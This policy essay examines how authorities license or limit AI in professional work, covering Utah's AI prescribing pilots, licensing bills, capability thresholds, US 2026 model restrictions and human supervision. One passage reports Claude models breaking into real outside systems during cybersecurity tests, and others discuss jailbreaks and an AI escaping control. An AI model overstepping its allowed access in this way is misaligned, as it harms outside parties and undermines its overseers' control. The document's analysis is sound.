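Using copies of a model in many clinics makes a fault easier to find if someone collects the reports. Suppose patients or staff report one wrong dose in a hundred. A medical board would hear about each weak doctor roughly once every two years. It could receive about 500 reports a year about the faulty model from across the country, but each of 1,000 clinics would see only one every two years and would probably treat it as an isolated mistake. Bressman and colleagues propose a public database of disciplined models, which would record a fault after the board had acted on it. The board would also need a central collection of raw reports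 to discover the fault.

Copies of a clinical AI system can share a fault, as identical pacemakers can, and the FDA has long experience with this problem. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the agency, which can then oversee a recall. Medical boards have no equivalent system because they judge one doctor at a time. This difference is a strong reason to keep part of the device framework under any AI licence.

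A gradual release would limit the harm further. If only ten of the clinics used the model in its first year, a fault of this size would cause at most 500 wrong doses. Complaints would reveal about five of them. Clinicians who read 300 randomly chosen records from those clinics would find about 15, so the board should not wait for complaints.

Once the model is in use everywhere, suspending it is much harder than suspending a doctor, because a million patients would lose their care on the same day. A board might therefore hesitate even with good evidence of harm. If clinics still had enough staff to take over the work in the meantime, the board could suspend only dose adjustment or order a return to the previous version.

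## Where have authorities allowed AI to do professional work, and within what limits?

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which software from the company Doctronic decides whether to renew patients' prescriptions. In the first stage, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and the plan is to withdraw that check step by step. Utah started the trial without waiting for a licensing scheme like those in the academic proposals.

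### Utah's prescription renewal pilot

A 2024 Utah law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive particular state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. As long as the company keeps to the terms, the state's licensing division promises not to act against it for unlicensed practice, or against the doctor whose name goes on the prescription, but patients can still sue.

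The agreement lasts twelve months from signature and can be extended once, by up to a year, so the pilot needed an extension to run beyond October 2026. Either side can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) argues that the system meets the FDA's definition of a medical device. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. The Associated Press reported in July 2026 (*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*) that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene, which lets the pilot continue but doesn't settle the legal question.

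To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the label and checks a national prescription network for newer prescriptions. It then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests, and applies clinical guidelines. If it approves the renewal, the pharmacist can see that an AI system issued it. A Doctronic doctor takes over if the case looks complicated, or if the patient or pharmacist asks for one.

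In a Utah pilot program, Doctronic's AI system can renew only drugs on an agreed list, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The list began with 192 entries, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamin D. The system may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

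The list excludes lithium, warfarin and methotrexate, which can do serious harm if the dose is slightly wrong. But it includes flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, and hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic that interacts with lithium. A patient on lithium could therefore ask the system to renew the diuretic, and the system would have to detect the dangerous interaction.

As evidence, Doctronic offered a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its system's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 per cent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent. Two of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Even if the figures are right, diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from judging whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years, so anyone who relied on the study had to make the correlation assumption.

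The pilot makes up for much of this by having doctors check the AI's actual work in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The agreement lists performance measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks.

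With 250 patients and 192 drugs, the average is about 1.3 patients per drug. Most patients will be taking the most common drugs, so the system could finish the first phase without a doctor having checked any of its renewals for some of the others. Monthly sampling is also a weak check on rare errors. If one renewal in 200 were wrong and doctors reviewed 50 renewals in a month, they would have a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake.

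### What the first results show

In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewing the prescription in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9 per cent. They thought the system had been too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it passed to them.

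A second doctor then reviewed the disputed renewals. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one doctor accepted the AI's recommendation. This procedure could only raise the figure, because the second doctor didn't review the renewals that the first had approved and might have objected to some of them. The State of Utah offered the medical board a fairer comparison in its slides *Healthcare AI*, stating that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, but it gave no numbers.

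The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small, though the state has begun an independent review. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to use independently. This objection deserves attention partly because the reviewers judged each renewal from what the AI had gathered. If the system failed to ask about fainting, a reviewer would have seen a seemingly complete record that didn't mention it. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' existing medical records, and the slides list better access to records among the pilot's later improvements.

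The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that no serious safety incident had come to the state's attention after about three months. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

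About seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. A founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had found it overcautious. The extra approvals would come from cases that the present version refers to a doctor, which the 91 per cent figure doesn't cover. The agreement does not require the system to return to the first phase after such a change. Vendors may alter an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received, a danger that the health law scholar Michelle Mello, quoted by TechTarget, calls "scope creep".

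### The missing standard of competence

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that the state had not consulted them, and that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every decision and that the board's role is advisory. The two sides have since formed a working group.

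Bressman goes further, comparing Utah with American medicine before 1910, when training varied widely and no common standard defined who was fit to practise. In his view, companies now set their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator that these are good enough, and study performance after release. Bressman also helped write one of the licensing proposals, so he has an alternative to promote, but Doctronic's agreement contains no pass marks, which supports his criticism.

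Utah has partly answered the complaint in a later pilot. Legion Health's system renews certain psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to agree with doctors on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91 per cent would fail the first test. That test isn't very precise, though, because a system with a long-run agreement rate of 97 per cent would have about one chance in eight of passing it by luck.

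A third pilot, which began in September, lets Nolla Health's system issue first prescriptions for acne. The table draws on ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew certain psychiatric drugs | Start or renew topical acne treatments for adults |
| Doctor approves each one first | 250 patients | 250 requests | 100 patients |
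| Doctor reviews each one afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% each month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample |

Nolla's system needs the fewest approvals before it can act alone, even though it starts treatments, which usually takes more judgement than renewing them. The state instead limited the possible harm by barring the system from prescribing tablets or treating severe acne, and by restricting it to treatments that people approved beforehand. These limits would not stop it from mistaking another condition for acne in a photograph of a face. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases.

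Bressman's common standard could add a set of invented cases for rare dangers such as the lithium interaction. None of the three pilots provides such cases. However, an examination would not show whether real patients photograph the right bottle or answer questions accurately. With about 40 more proposals waiting, Utah could reasonably use both an examination and pilots.

### A permanent licence for AI providers

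The Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours market-based policy, wants states to replace one-off waivers with a permanent licence. Its model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would license companies to run clinical AI services. Whether a company needs a licence would depend on how independently its system works and how urgent the patient's condition is.

| Condition | System gives information | System advises | System acts under supervision | System acts alone |
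|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, or L2 if it orders tests, drugs or devices | L3 |
| Chronic or non-critical | Exempt | Exempt | L2 | L3 |
| Critical or time-sensitive | Exempt | L1, if people rely on it in place of their own judgement | L2 | L3 |

An exempt company can choose to be licensed at level L0, for example so that insurers will pay it separately. Each licence also has a class. Class A covers services that rely on the state's authority over medicine and have no FDA clearance, class B covers products the FDA has cleared, and class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring that don't involve diagnosis.

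The condition tiers are hard to apply to any system that talks to patients before anyone knows what is wrong. A headache may be a migraine or a bleed on the brain, and advice about a migraine is exempt while advice about a bleed may need a licence. The bill sets the tier by how the patient presents at the time, but the chatbots in the study by Bean and colleagues sometimes failed to judge this correctly.

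New licences would normally be provisional for two years. During that time the regulator could limit how many patients the system treats, where it is used or which conditions it treats, and could require doctors to review cases. To get a full licence, or to move from L2 to L3, the company would have to show that its system performs at least as well as a reasonably careful human in the same specialty. The test may include results for particular groups of patients, but the bill does not require them, so a system that adjusts doses better than doctors on average could qualify even if it is often wrong for people with kidney disease.

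Another clause would weaken the provisional limits. Caps on patient numbers and places would not apply to people with several chronic conditions, or to those who live where doctors are scarce, if a doctor supports their request. According to Doctronic's application, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, so a cap might restrict little in a similar state. Patients with several conditions also tend to take the most drugs, which makes unusual combinations more likely.

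The bill would make restrictions hard to pass. The governor would appoint a nine-member board of four clinicians, one member of the public and four experts in fields such as AI, ethics or patient safety. Any general rule that significantly narrows what licensed systems may do would need six votes and written findings that it addresses a well-evidenced risk in the least restrictive way. Four members could therefore block a restriction that the other five supported. Rules that widen what the systems may do would not need six votes.

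Cicero's reason is that professions can use safety rules to keep out competitors. That does happen, but evidence of a weak spot often begins as a few odd cases, and the bill's standard would encourage waiting for more. The regulator could still suspend or restrict an individual licence without the board's vote. The cause of a failure might be hard to find, because companies must keep a copy of every version of their software for two years, but not of a general-purpose language model whose internals they cannot access.

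The August 2026 text still has blanks for the state's name and the cap on damages, and Cicero names no state that has adopted it. Most state legislatures had finished for the year by then, so this version's first real chance of passing is in 2027. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, has posted nearly the same text under the title *Clinical AI Services Act*. That version is a draft for members to debate, and it becomes ALEC policy only if the legislators on the council's board approve it.

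Federal law would still apply in any state that passed the bill. U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) would let an AI system count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs if both the state and the FDA had authorised it. David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced it in January 2025. In April 2026, Legisletter's *H.R. 238* (2026) listed no cosponsors and no action since the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Even if it became law, Doctronic would need FDA authorisation to benefit from it, and Bressman noted in April that the agency had yet to authorise any generative AI model.

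### A law firm that may not cite cases

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority in England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, from the first reminder letter to trial preparation.

The regulator authorised a firm rather than examining the software as it would a trainee solicitor. It first asked how the firm would check the work, protect clients' information, avoid conflicts of interest and guard against invented material. The system needs the client's approval before each step, and named solicitors are accountable for what it produces. Philip Young, one of the founders, planned to check every output at first and move to sampling later, much as in Utah.

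The system is also not allowed to propose case law, which the regulator considered a high-risk area for language models. Their tendency to invent cases is well documented. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist, after the claimant had used AI tools for research. An undisputed debt claim rarely needs case law, so the ban has little effect on Garfield's clients.

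The £10,000 ceiling limits what a client can lose, but it is a poor guide to difficulty, because a £4,000 dispute over a badly drafted contract may be harder than a £40,000 unpaid invoice. If the debtor raises a legal defence that depends on earlier cases, a system that can't propose relevant cases may leave the client with a weaker reply. The client or a solicitor then has to notice that the claim has become too complicated for the system.

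### Work that the law reserves for people

Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, only a licensed professional may offer therapy to the public. A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist would. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a similar law the same year.

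JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports that before this approval, Utah had already made an agreement with ElizaChat, an app that schools can offer teenagers for their mental health. The class C licence in the Cicero Institute's bill would also allow AI therapy. In its summary of the bill, the institute criticises Illinois, California and Colorado for banning or heavily restricting AI.

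The Illinois law has some advantages where an AI system's weaknesses are hard to find. Therapy is private, its failures may not show for months, and a distressed client may not recognise bad advice, so a regulator would struggle to collect the evidence needed for staged permission. But the ban covers even systems that help people, whatever their test results. The law also exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so someone in distress can still confide in a general chatbot without the checks that a permit would bring.

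### Do the limits follow measured weaknesses?

The limits mostly follow perceived risk. Utah excluded controlled drugs because people abuse them, and Doctronic left out injections as a precaution. Neither decision was based on a test showing that the software handled those drugs worse than others. The £10,000 ceiling, the ban on tablets for acne and Cicero's condition tiers likewise reflect how much harm a mistake could do. Garfield's ban on case law is the clearest exception. Utah also removed one drug from Doctronic's list after seeing early data, but gave no reason in its slides.

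When nobody knows where a system is weak, it is sensible to limit it to tasks where mistakes do little harm. A wrong renewal of vitamin D will rarely hurt anyone, even if the system has an undetected fault with vitamins. But such limits can also keep a system from work it does well, and they give little protection when an ordinary task, such as renewing a common diuretic, carries a rare danger that is easy to miss.

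Utah already has some of the evidence it needs to set more precise limits. In the disputed renewals, the doctors often wanted a recent laboratory result, so the state could require one before the system renews any drug that needs regular blood tests, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. An ordinary program could enforce this rule. To go further, Utah would have to publish the results by drug and by type of patient. If most of the 9 per cent involved a few heart drugs, the state could return those drugs to doctors and let the rest of the list move to the next phase.

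## How should rules treat a system that is dangerous in one domain and weak in others?

Utah's limits protect patients from software that may not be good enough at its job. A model that is very good at breaking into computer networks needs a different kind of rule, and its overall score may not show the danger. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later programming model, scored 76 per cent in November. If the exercise were one of ten equally weighted tests and the other nine scores didn't change, the average would rise by about five percentage points, which would look like an ordinary update.

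### Why training compute can miss the danger

Lawmakers have often relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives two reasons why compute appealed to lawmakers. For several years models improved predictably as developers added computing power and data, so authorities could roughly forecast how capable the next one would be. Also, only a few companies could afford the chips and electricity, which made them easy to watch.

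Even a correct forecast covers a model's general ability, not its particular strengths. Two models with the same training compute can differ greatly at hacking if one was trained on software and the other on novels. Biden's order partly allowed for this by setting a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on DNA and other biological sequences.

The forecasts have also become less reliable. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many of the leading ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the limit. It was an early example of a model that reasons at length before answering,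 and the training total doesn't include the computing used for that reasoning.

Even the total computing used to train a model is hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count a training run that failed halfway, or the computing that another model used to write the training material. If a model kept learning after release, its total would keep rising.

A compute limit can still be an easy first way to decide which models need closer testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful models will soon exceed any limit set today. But as computing gets cheaper, many ordinary models will exceed it too, and a regulator with few experts would waste time on them. The European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, regardless of its training compute. Caputo still expects the compute limit to matter most in practice because it gives officials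 a clear cutoff.

### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

The leading developers measure dangerous abilities directly under their own safety frameworks. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a single dangerous domain that trigger extra safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each category has two thresholds, which OpenAI defines in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. Because the thresholds apply to each category separately, a poor result in biology does not offset a strong one in hacking.

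The safeguards also differ by domain. The table follows *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which presents the last item in the cybersecurity row as uncertain.

| Domain | What a High rating requires |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security against theft of the model, and protection against misuse before outside release |
| Cybersecurity | The same, and probably protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company |
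| AI self-improvement | Security against theft of the model |

Anthropic's policy has a similar structure. By March 2025 it had one threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and two more for AI research. Anthropic describes the first research threshold as the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and the second as the ability to dramatically speed up AI progress.

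OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold shows how a test result can lead to safeguards. After the capture-the-flag score jumped, the company said in December 2025 that it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, received that rating, so OpenAI had to protect them against theft and misuse. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, after further tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability in a new model. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard because failing to find a dangerous capability is weak evidence that it is absent. But the April 2025 framework had not yet specified safeguards for the Critical level.

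Thresholds also protect only against listed dangers. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework, and in 2025 it was still working out how to test for nuclear and radiological risks. Dangers can also arise from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a skilled autonomous agent that has no secret information about pathogens and a much weaker model that does. Each might stay below the biological threshold when tested alone, but together they could cross it.

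A company can also change thresholds it set for itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's protections in place in time, and that it substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. But such frameworks have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, which makes them harder to abandon altogether.

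### Does weakness elsewhere make a strong system safer?

Morris and colleagues see reasons for both answers. They describe a "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish legend, in which a system with superhuman coding skill but little awareness of context might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 fit this description fairly well. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. The testers had told the models that the tests were simulated, and Anthropic judged that the models gave too little weight to signs that the systems were real.

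A system with large gaps may be unable to carry out a complicated plan unless people fill them, and is therefore less likely to escape human control. Suppose an attack has five necessary steps. The system succeeds at each of four steps 95 per cent of the time and at the fifth 20 per cent of the time, and its failures are independent. Acting alone, it will complete the attack about 16 per cent of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.2). If a criminal reliably does the fifth step, the figure rises to about 81 per cent. The weakness is some protection against a system that acts by itself, but very little against a person who wants to misuse it, so a developer should not relax a threshold for cyberattacks or weapons because the model is bad at something else.

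The example also suggests why improvement in a system's weakest abilities, which Morris and colleagues call a rising floor, may be a warning sign. If the system's success rate at the fifth step rose from 20 to 80 per cent, it would complete the attack alone 65 per cent of the time. Raising its success rate at one of the stronger steps from 95 to 99 per cent would increase the completion rate to only 17 per cent. A model could therefore become more dangerous while its jaggedness index fell.

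Morris and colleagues go further and expect a rising floor to make new dangerous strengths more likely, though they offer no measurements. The general factor in models' scores gives the idea some support. But if developers create each strength by training for it, hacking ability could jump while the floor stayed the same. Morris and colleagues warn that such a jump could surprise anyone who tracked only the floor.

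### Model, use or developer?

A law on dangerous AI could apply to a model, to particular uses, or to the company that develops the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer regulating the company for the most advanced systems.

| Regulated object | Example | Suits | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | SB 1047's compute limit | Dangerous abilities that every copy has | Stolen training methods, combinations of models |
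| Use | A Texan bill, HB 1709, on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending | Weaknesses at a particular job | Faults that arise in training and that users can't detect |
| Developer | Duties for companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Security, use inside the company, interactions between models | Dangerous models from smaller developers |

They compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A model that is harmless today may likewise become dangerous if someone steals it, combines it with another model or changes its filters. If the rules apply to developers, regulators also don't have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. The company could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in the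 models it was training, storing or running.

Using spending as the trigger also avoids rewarding developers for not testing their models. If a law applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, a developer could stay outside it by not looking for those abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's case against regulating uses is less convincing when the concern is a system's weakness in some domain. They note that HB 1709 might have required a small firm to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This example supports drafting such laws more narrowly. A clinic still needs to know whether a system gets doses right, and it can't learn that from rules about the developer's size or security. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some regulation of uses may be warranted, and their proposal covers only the risks of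 the most advanced systems.

The strongest objection to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers too small for it to cover. Their own criticism of compute limits strengthens this objection, because if better methods let a small model outperform large ones, they may also let a company with a modest budget build something dangerous. Caputo, too, expects more companies to reach the leading edge if scale matters less. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the biggest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need separate rules. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for everyone else. They think strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement, so they put more hope in strengthening power grids and other infrastructure against attack.

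Some laws combine the approaches. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. It regulates developers' conduct, including how they manage catastrophic risks, but it still uses a compute threshold and so has some of the same faults as other compute-based rules. A small company with a dangerous biological model would escape its main duties.

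### American reviews and restrictions in 2026

The US government has recently concentrated on one dangerous strength, the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at this. The announcement led to an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

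Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the department barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It believed the government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. The company had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but the government's letter gave no specific details to check its account against.

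The government lifted the controls on 30 June. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. These safeguards addressed one domain, although the controls had made the models unavailable for all work. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It released the model broadly after the administration approved this in July. OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

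*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the argument is good. After Anthropic lost two products for almost three weeks, no competitor could treat a government request as entirely optional. Still, the arrangement lacks much of what makes a licence fair or useful, including a published standard and a clear way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "the worst version" of licensing because the June decision was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds.

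The legal basis is also weak. Just Security argues that the courts would quickly block a compulsory permit that has no statute behind it, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers export-control law a strained fit. Anthropic and Conner think the government should be able to restrict a dangerous model, but through a process Congress has set out in law.

A government benchmark is still a better idea than a compute limit, because it measures the dangerous ability itself. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls it a "sturdier foundation" than Biden's order. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) explains that drug approval works partly because regulators can identify the product, know most of the harms to look for (such as liver damage) and can see the company's trials. Advanced AI meets these conditions poorly, but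 the benchmark's focus on hacking helps, because the harms from hacking are better defined than those from AI in general and examiners can count how many systems a model breaks into.

The same concentration leaves a large gap, because under the order's wording a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary scheme may miss developers who decline to take part. Outsiders can't tell how many decline. The agencies finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, and DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the models the framework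 covers as unknown.

### Why a cleared model may still be unfit for a clinic

A security review tests whether a model is too capable at something harmful, so a model can pass because it is incompetent. For example, one system might solve 5 per cent of the hacking problems and get one drug dose in ten wrong, while another solves 90 per cent and gets one dose in a thousand wrong. The reviewers would have no reason to delay the first system and good reason to study the second, though a clinic would want the second. If anything, a low hacking score is slight evidence that a model will do worse at clinical work, because models that are weak on one test tend to be weaker on others.

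A capable model may also return to the market because its developer has added safeguards, as Fable 5 did. Its return is not evidence of skill with doses, and the safeguards may make it less useful. According to Anthropic, many users had complained even before the June restriction that Fable's protections were too broad. A filter meant to block cyberattacks could also block a hospital engineer's request for help repairing a flaw in an infusion pump. A hospital that relies on such a model should therefore repeat its own tests whenever the developer tightens the safeguards, even if the government has just cleared the new version.

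## Can human supervision cover the weak spots, and who answers for failures?

A hospital that tests its AI system after every update will still miss some weak spots, and it will usually rely on a doctor or nurse to notice the resulting mistakes. That person has to know when to doubt the system, be able to judge its output, and have the time and authority to stop it. Reviewers may meet only some of these conditions. In Utah, doctors could refuse any prescription renewal, but they judged each one from information the software had gathered, so they could not see what it had failed to collect.

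### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, divide supervision into control and oversight. Control aims to prevent failures by setting limits before a system runs or intervening while it runs. Oversight works through an organisation's policies or reviews past events. It mostly finds and corrects failures, or gives people a reason to avoid them in future. For example, a maximum rate built into a drug pump is control, and a committee's review of last month's records is oversight.

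Oversight can prevent harm only if the supervisor can intervene. For example, an alarm about an unusual dose protects the patient only if the nurse who hears it can stop the pump in time. Reviewing decisions afterwards works much better for reversible mistakes, such as approving a fraudulent bank payment, than for a toxic dose.

Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a simple measure of supervision. Suppose a hospital reviews 10 per cent of its records, reviewers recognise half of the mistakes in them, and staff correct 80 per cent of those. The hospital then corrects 4 per cent of all mistakes (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8). The review may still reveal a pattern, but it directly helps very few patients.

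A doctor who must approve every order reviews them all, so the result depends on whether the doctor notices errors and has the power to act on them. Manheim and Homewood list many reasons why such supervision fails, including boredom, too many alerts, loss of skill and too little time to understand the output. They do not accept a human's presence alone as evidence of supervision. For each risk, they would have an organisation document what the supervisor does, what makes this possible, how it could fail and when someone will review the arrangement. A change of use can remove the conditions that supervision relied on. For example, a self-driving car that needs a passenger who can take over in heavy rain has no supervisor when it carries only children.

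### Do people know when to doubt an AI system?

In the 2023 experiment that gave jagged capabilities their name, Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues randomly assigned 758 management consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. Some did 18 tasks that suited the model, all involved in launching a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 finished 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 per cent higher.

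The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to develop, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers included details in the notes that changed what the figures meant, so that GPT-4 would tend to get the task wrong. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of the consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who also had the introduction. A little training evidently did not teach people when to distrust the model. Graders also preferred the written advice of consultants who had used GPT-4, even when the recommendation was wrong.

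The researchers chose a task that would mislead GPT-4, so the experiment shows what can happen when a model is wrong but not how often it happens. A current model might well solve the same case. But where a newer model fails, consultants would still have trouble spotting the error, because its wrong answers are at least as well written as GPT-4's.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form such expectations. They showed people whether a person or a model had answered one question correctly, then asked how likely the same person or model was to answer another correctly. They collected nearly 19,000 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. A statistical program could learn the patterns in these judgements, so the researchers could estimate which questions people would trust a model with after seeing it succeed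 or fail on others.

When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them. People who had seen GPT-4 answer a hard question trusted it with others that it could not answer, but they expected less of a weaker model and used it more cautiously. Individual users were making the correlation assumption, and in this case it did more harm when the model was better.

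Supervisors need to be able to judge answers on their merits, because better intuition would not catch every failure. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, models answered three questions correctly and failed a nearly identical fourth. Experience with the first three would give a supervisor no reason to check the fourth more closely.

### Does a doctor's review improve the result?

In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA* that human review of AI's decisions may soon do patients more harm than good. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, concerns mental work such as taking histories, diagnosing and choosing treatments. They contend that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, having a doctor correct it is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

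Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's own. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone.

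Emanuel and colleagues attribute this partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency to overrule a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on the subject have found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The consultants made the opposite mistake and accepted bad advice. A reviewer can make either mistake, so the value of review depends on how often each happens.

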